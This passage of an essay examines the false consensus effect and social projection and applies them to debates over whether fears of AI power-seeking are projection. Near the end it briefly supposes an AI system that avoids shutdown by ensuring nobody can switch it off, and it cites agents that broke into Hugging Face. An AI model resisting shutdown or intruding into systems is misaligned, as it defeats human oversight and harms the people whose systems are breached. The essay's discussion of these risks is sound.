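In every row, the students who made a choice thought it was more common than the other students did. But they didn't always overestimate how many people agreed with them. Students who wanted to write a paper alone underestimated how large their majority was, and those who agreed to wear the sandwich board were almost exactly right. The students who refused to wear it greatly overestimated their numbers, thinking they were the majority when they were a minority.

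The students also rated the character of two people, one said to have worn the board and one said to have refused. Students who had themselves refused drew stronger conclusions about the wearer than about the refuser, while students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. If selfishness works the same way, a generous person will take a selfish act as a sign of bad character, while a selfish person will think most people would have done the same.

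Later studies have found the effect many times. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues that found a moderate effect across 115 tests from 23 studies. More recent research found it among lobbyists and journalists, whose estimates of public opinion reflected their own views.

People seem especially likely to project moral traits. Kibeom Lee and colleagues in 2009, and Isabel Thielmann, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler in 2020, found that honesty-humility is among the traits in which people most readily assume others resemble them. This trait covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed, so it is nearly the opposite of selfishness. A greedy person may therefore judge other people's greed less reliably than their talkativeness.

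People may also project impulses they don't act on. Simão and Mata (2023), in *Self-other differences in social mindfulness*, note that people tend to expect others to be more immoral than themselves, and trace beliefs about other people's selfishness to people's own selfish impulses. On this account, a woman who leaves the last slice of cake for someone else may still expect the next person to take it, because she was tempted to take it herself.

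### When projection is good reasoning

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that projection need not be irrational. In *A message from psychologists to economists*, Dawes (1999) asks the reader to imagine two people estimating what share of the chips in a bag are blue. One draws a blue chip and the other a red one. They should now give different estimates, although at most one can be right. A person's own choice is like a chip from a bag of everybody's choices. It is only one chip, but ignoring it would mean throwing away evidence.

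Suppose a woman is about to play a prisoner's dilemma and has no idea how other people play. She considers every possible share of cooperators, θ, from 0 to 1, equally likely. Then she notices that she wants to cooperate. This is more likely to happen in a population with many cooperators, so by the usual rule for updating beliefs she should now give each value of θ a weight of 2θ. Her best estimate of the share of cooperators is the average of θ under those weights:

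∫₀¹ θ × 2θ dθ = 2/3

A defector who reasoned in the same way would expect one third of others to cooperate. More generally, someone who has seen *k* cooperators among *n* people, counting himself, should expect a share of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of others to cooperate.

The students' estimates for the sandwich board, 62% and 33%, are close to two thirds and one third, which would be the right answers for someone who knew only their own choice. Stanford students presumably knew a lot about other Stanford students, so they should have relied less on their own choice.

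Projection often improves people's guesses about others. Dawes describes a study in which students in Oregon guessed how most students at Berkeley had answered questions from a personality test. They were fairly accurate when they guessed that the majority agreed with them, and had no accuracy when they guessed that it didn't. But this reasoning, though sound, can mislead people with unusual views, who will tend to overestimate how many others share them.

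People also project more than Dawes's argument justifies. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, had 122 students say whether they agreed with 40 statements and estimate how many adults would agree with each. Students gave higher estimates for statements they agreed with (average correlation 0.35). This could be good reasoning, because most people are in the majority most of the time. But students also tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they agreed with, relative to the others (correlation 0.16), which good reasoning can't explain. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the right answer after each estimate clearly reduced it.

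In another of their experiments, people still gave too much weight to their own answers after learning that 20 randomly chosen others had all answered the same way. By the formula above, if all 20 say yes, someone who would also say yes should expect 22/23 of the population (about 96%) to say yes, while someone who would say no should expect 21/23 (about 91%). The difference is only about four percentage points.

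### Projection in the prisoner's dilemma

Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski reported in 1970 that competitive players in a prisoner's dilemma expected most other people to compete, while cooperative players expected a mixture. Projection alone would make cooperators expect others to cooperate, so Kelley and Stahelski also looked at what happens during play. Competitors provoke much of the defection they meet by defecting themselves.

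Projection can also help cooperators. Orbell and Dawes, in *A “Cognitive Miser” Theory of Cooperators Advantage*, consider players who are free to decline a game and who expect potential partners to choose as they would. With the payoffs from the Warwick prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator who expects two thirds of others to cooperate expects to earn

2/3 × 48 + 1/3 × 12 = 36

and a defector who expects one third to cooperate expects to earn

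1/3 × 50 + 2/3 × 25 ≈ 33.3

If anyone can take 35 points instead of playing, the cooperators will play and the defectors will leave. The cooperators then play only with one another and earn 48 points each, which is more than the defectors get, even though nobody can tell who is trustworthy. This advantage would disappear if some defectors realised that the people who stayed were mostly cooperators.

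Projection might even lead a selfish person to cooperate. In *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas*, Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone (2012) propose that people cooperate to the extent that they believe others respond as they do. With the Warwick payoffs, a player can expect more points from cooperating if she thinks her partner is more than about 62% likely to match her choice, whichever she makes. This reasoning is controversial because her choice doesn't cause her partner's, and she would earn more by defecting whatever he does. But if people do reason this way, some of the cooperation in one-off games comes from expecting others to be similar, and is weak evidence that players care about their partners.

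### Minds from a different population

Dawes's argument requires that the person who is projecting and the person she is judging come from the same bag. The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, states this condition precisely. He imagines a population that leans one of two ways, for instance towards cooperating or towards defecting, and nobody knows which. Each person's own inclination follows the general lean with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.8, two people share an inclination with probability

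0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

so each is a reasonable guide to the other. Vanberg thinks people are justified in assuming such a common lean because members of a species and a culture share tastes and ideas about what is appropriate.

Now replace the second person with a machine whose inclination has no connection to how people lean, and is equally likely to go either way. The probability that it shares the first person's inclination is

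0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

so her own inclination tells her nothing about the machine.

Projection can fail even between groups of people. Dawes describes a study by Stephen Hoch in which business students predicted consumers' answers to a survey. The students' own answers were negatively related to the consumers' answers, so the students would have predicted better by assuming that consumers were unlike them.

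Bostrom suggests that projecting our own motives would probably help us understand an extraterrestrial better than an AI system. The extraterrestrial would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also feel loyalty to its group or resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. But Bostrom makes an exception for a digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit the motives of the person it came from.

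Language models fall somewhere between a copied brain and a completely alien machine, because developers train them on human writing. A person's own sense of fairness may therefore help her predict what a model will say is fair. It is less useful for predicting what the model will do, since Gemini 2.0 Flash almost always cooperated in one experiment and almost never did in another.

People may already project less onto minds that seem unlike theirs. Krueger and Clement mention an earlier study in which people projected too much onto the general population and their own sex, but not onto the other sex. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) also say in *Heuristic Trust* that people project more strongly onto others who resemble them. If so, someone who thinks of AI as alien should project relatively little onto it.

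Research on religious belief suggests the opposite. In 2009 Nicholas Epley and colleagues reported that believers' own opinions were closer to their estimates of God's opinions than to their estimates of other people's. When the researchers shifted people's views on an issue, those people's estimates of God's views tended to shift too. People who believe that God is always right, and who think that they are right, have an obvious reason to expect God to agree with them. Someone who imagines a superintelligence as perfectly wise could reason the same way and conclude that it would share her values.

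### The accusation against people who fear AI

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories about AI disasters project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He thought they wrongly assume that very intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or take over the world. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, used Pinker's argument in his column *Apocalypse A.I.*, where he wrote that predictions of doom often rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence.

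The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in 2019. They wrote that the wish to dominate comes from the evolutionary history of social animals, and that machines without that history have no reason to share the wish. In a 2017 essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang accused technologists of a different projection. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this system resembled a technology company that pursues growth whatever the consequences, and that when people in Silicon Valley imagine superintelligence, they imagine their own kind of capitalism.

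The best-known arguments that AI is dangerous also include warnings against projection. Bostrom opens his account of the orthogonality thesis with one, and quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on old magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that the monster would find her attractive. Pinker even accepts something close to the orthogonality thesis, writing that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". Bostrom could agree and still expect trouble, because an agent with no wish to dominate anyone might have a use for things that people need.

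The philosopher Émile Torres (2017) makes this reply to Shermer in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, pointing out that builders who don't hate ants still destroy ant colonies to make room for houses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gives an example from finance. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. The software had no malice or ambition, but it was good at carrying out instructions that its programmers had not meant to give it.

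These replies answer Pinker and LeCun fairly well, but Chiang's criticism is harder to dismiss. Bostrom's argument requires a machine that pursues its goal consistently without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, though the machine need not crave power. Chiang regards the ability to ask this question as insight, which he thinks people usually have and companies often lack. If technologists assume that a machine would lack insight because their companies do, they may be projecting after all. Müller and Cannon raise a similar objection to the orthogonality thesis, and the incoherent behaviour that Hägele and colleagues found in language models is another reason to question whether a machine would be a single-minded maximiser.

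But technologists also build the systems they make predictions about. Bostrom notes that one can partly predict what an AI system will do from who builds it and what goals they want it to have. If a company that cares only about growth trains a system to increase growth, the company's motives are good evidence about the system's behaviour.

MIRI goes further, saying that how well intelligence goes with virtue in humans is unlikely to be a useful starting point for estimating the danger from AI. It suggests asking instead how often wild animals treat people as friends, and how often as obstacles or food. Years later, companies trained chatbots on vast amounts of human text, which makes evidence about people somewhat more relevant than it was when MIRI wrote. And wild animals evolved to compete for food and territory, so they are not obviously a better model for a machine that engineers have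 trained to be helpful.

### Projecting kindness

People who expect a superior mind to be kind may also be projecting. Pinker criticised others for imagining AI as an alpha male, then suggested that it might naturally develop along "female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. This replaces one human pattern with a more agreeable one. He may have meant only to show that domination isn't inevitable, and the suggestion works for that purpose. But as a prediction, it would need the same kind of support he asks of people who fear AI.

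Shermer makes a similar mistake when he borrows an argument from the science writer Michael Chorost, who says that as soon as an AI system wants anything, it will live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from us for behaving badly. This assumes that people could still punish the system effectively and that it would respond as a person might. A system that wanted to avoid being switched off could behave well, or it could make sure that nobody was able to switch it off. A reader commenting on Shermer's column thought it "pretty obvious" that intelligence and pacifism go together, and hoped that AI systems would one day love people as people love their dogs.

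The debate about extraterrestrials has the same two sides. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a civilisation old enough to contact us would probably be peaceful, because a warlike one would have destroyed itself with its own technology. He seems to have based this view on what he hoped humanity would become. Stephen Hawking drew on the worst of human history when he warned in 2010 that a visit from aliens might turn out like Columbus's arrival in America, which went badly for Native Americans.

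Each of them nevertheless had an argument that doesn't depend on projection. Sagan's was about survival and applies to any species that can build weapons that could destroy it. But it shows at most that old civilisations have stopped fighting among themselves. Humans have often been loyal to their own group and indifferent to outsiders, so a species at peace with itself might still treat us badly.

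Hawking's fear gains some support if we consider which civilisations we would be likely to meet. Suppose 1% of advanced civilisations are expansionist and visit 1,000 inhabited planets each, while the rest visit one each. Expansionists would then make about 91% of all visits, so a planet's first visitors would probably be expansionists, even though few civilisations are. Expansionists need not be hostile, and nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that visitors may not resemble typical aliens.

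### Whether a projected belief can be true

Most of the studies described here concern people judging other people, so they don't show whether fear of AI comes from projection. To test this, researchers could use the slider that Qi and colleagues developed to measure how much weight each participant gives to someone else's welfare. They could then ask participants to predict how a stranger and an AI system would divide the same money. If people project onto AI, selfish participants should expect more selfishness from the AI system than generous participants do. Pinker's accusation is more specific. If it is right, people who want power over others should be the most likely to expect AI to seek power.

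A correlation between people's motives and their expectations of AI could have explanations other than projection. Selfish people might be pessimistic about everything, or they might notice real dangers that more trusting people miss. Researchers could partly address this by checking whether participants' expectations of AI vary with specific motives, such as greed or spite, and not just with general pessimism.

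Even proof of projection would not show that the fears are mistaken. A man who is having an affair may suspect his wife of the same because he knows how easy it is to lie. His suspicion has a bad source, but she may still be having an affair. If a friend has seen her with someone else, that evidence is as good as it would be if the husband were faithful.

If we learn that someone's belief comes from projection, we should change how much weight we give their opinion. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of seeking power, and a pundit has a 90% chance of predicting that it will, whether or not it actually would. His prediction is no evidence either way, so the chance stays at 20%. His bias is no reason to lower it to 5%. MIRI makes the same point about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive: reversing an unreliable forecast doesn't produce a reliable one.

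The source of a belief matters most when there is little other evidence, as when an expert gives a probability of disaster from intuition and can't explain it, and much less when someone gives premises that others can check. Even if a power-hungry man was the first to notice that a machine could have a use for resources that people need, whether his argument is sound depends on what such machines would do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are better evidence about that than his character is.
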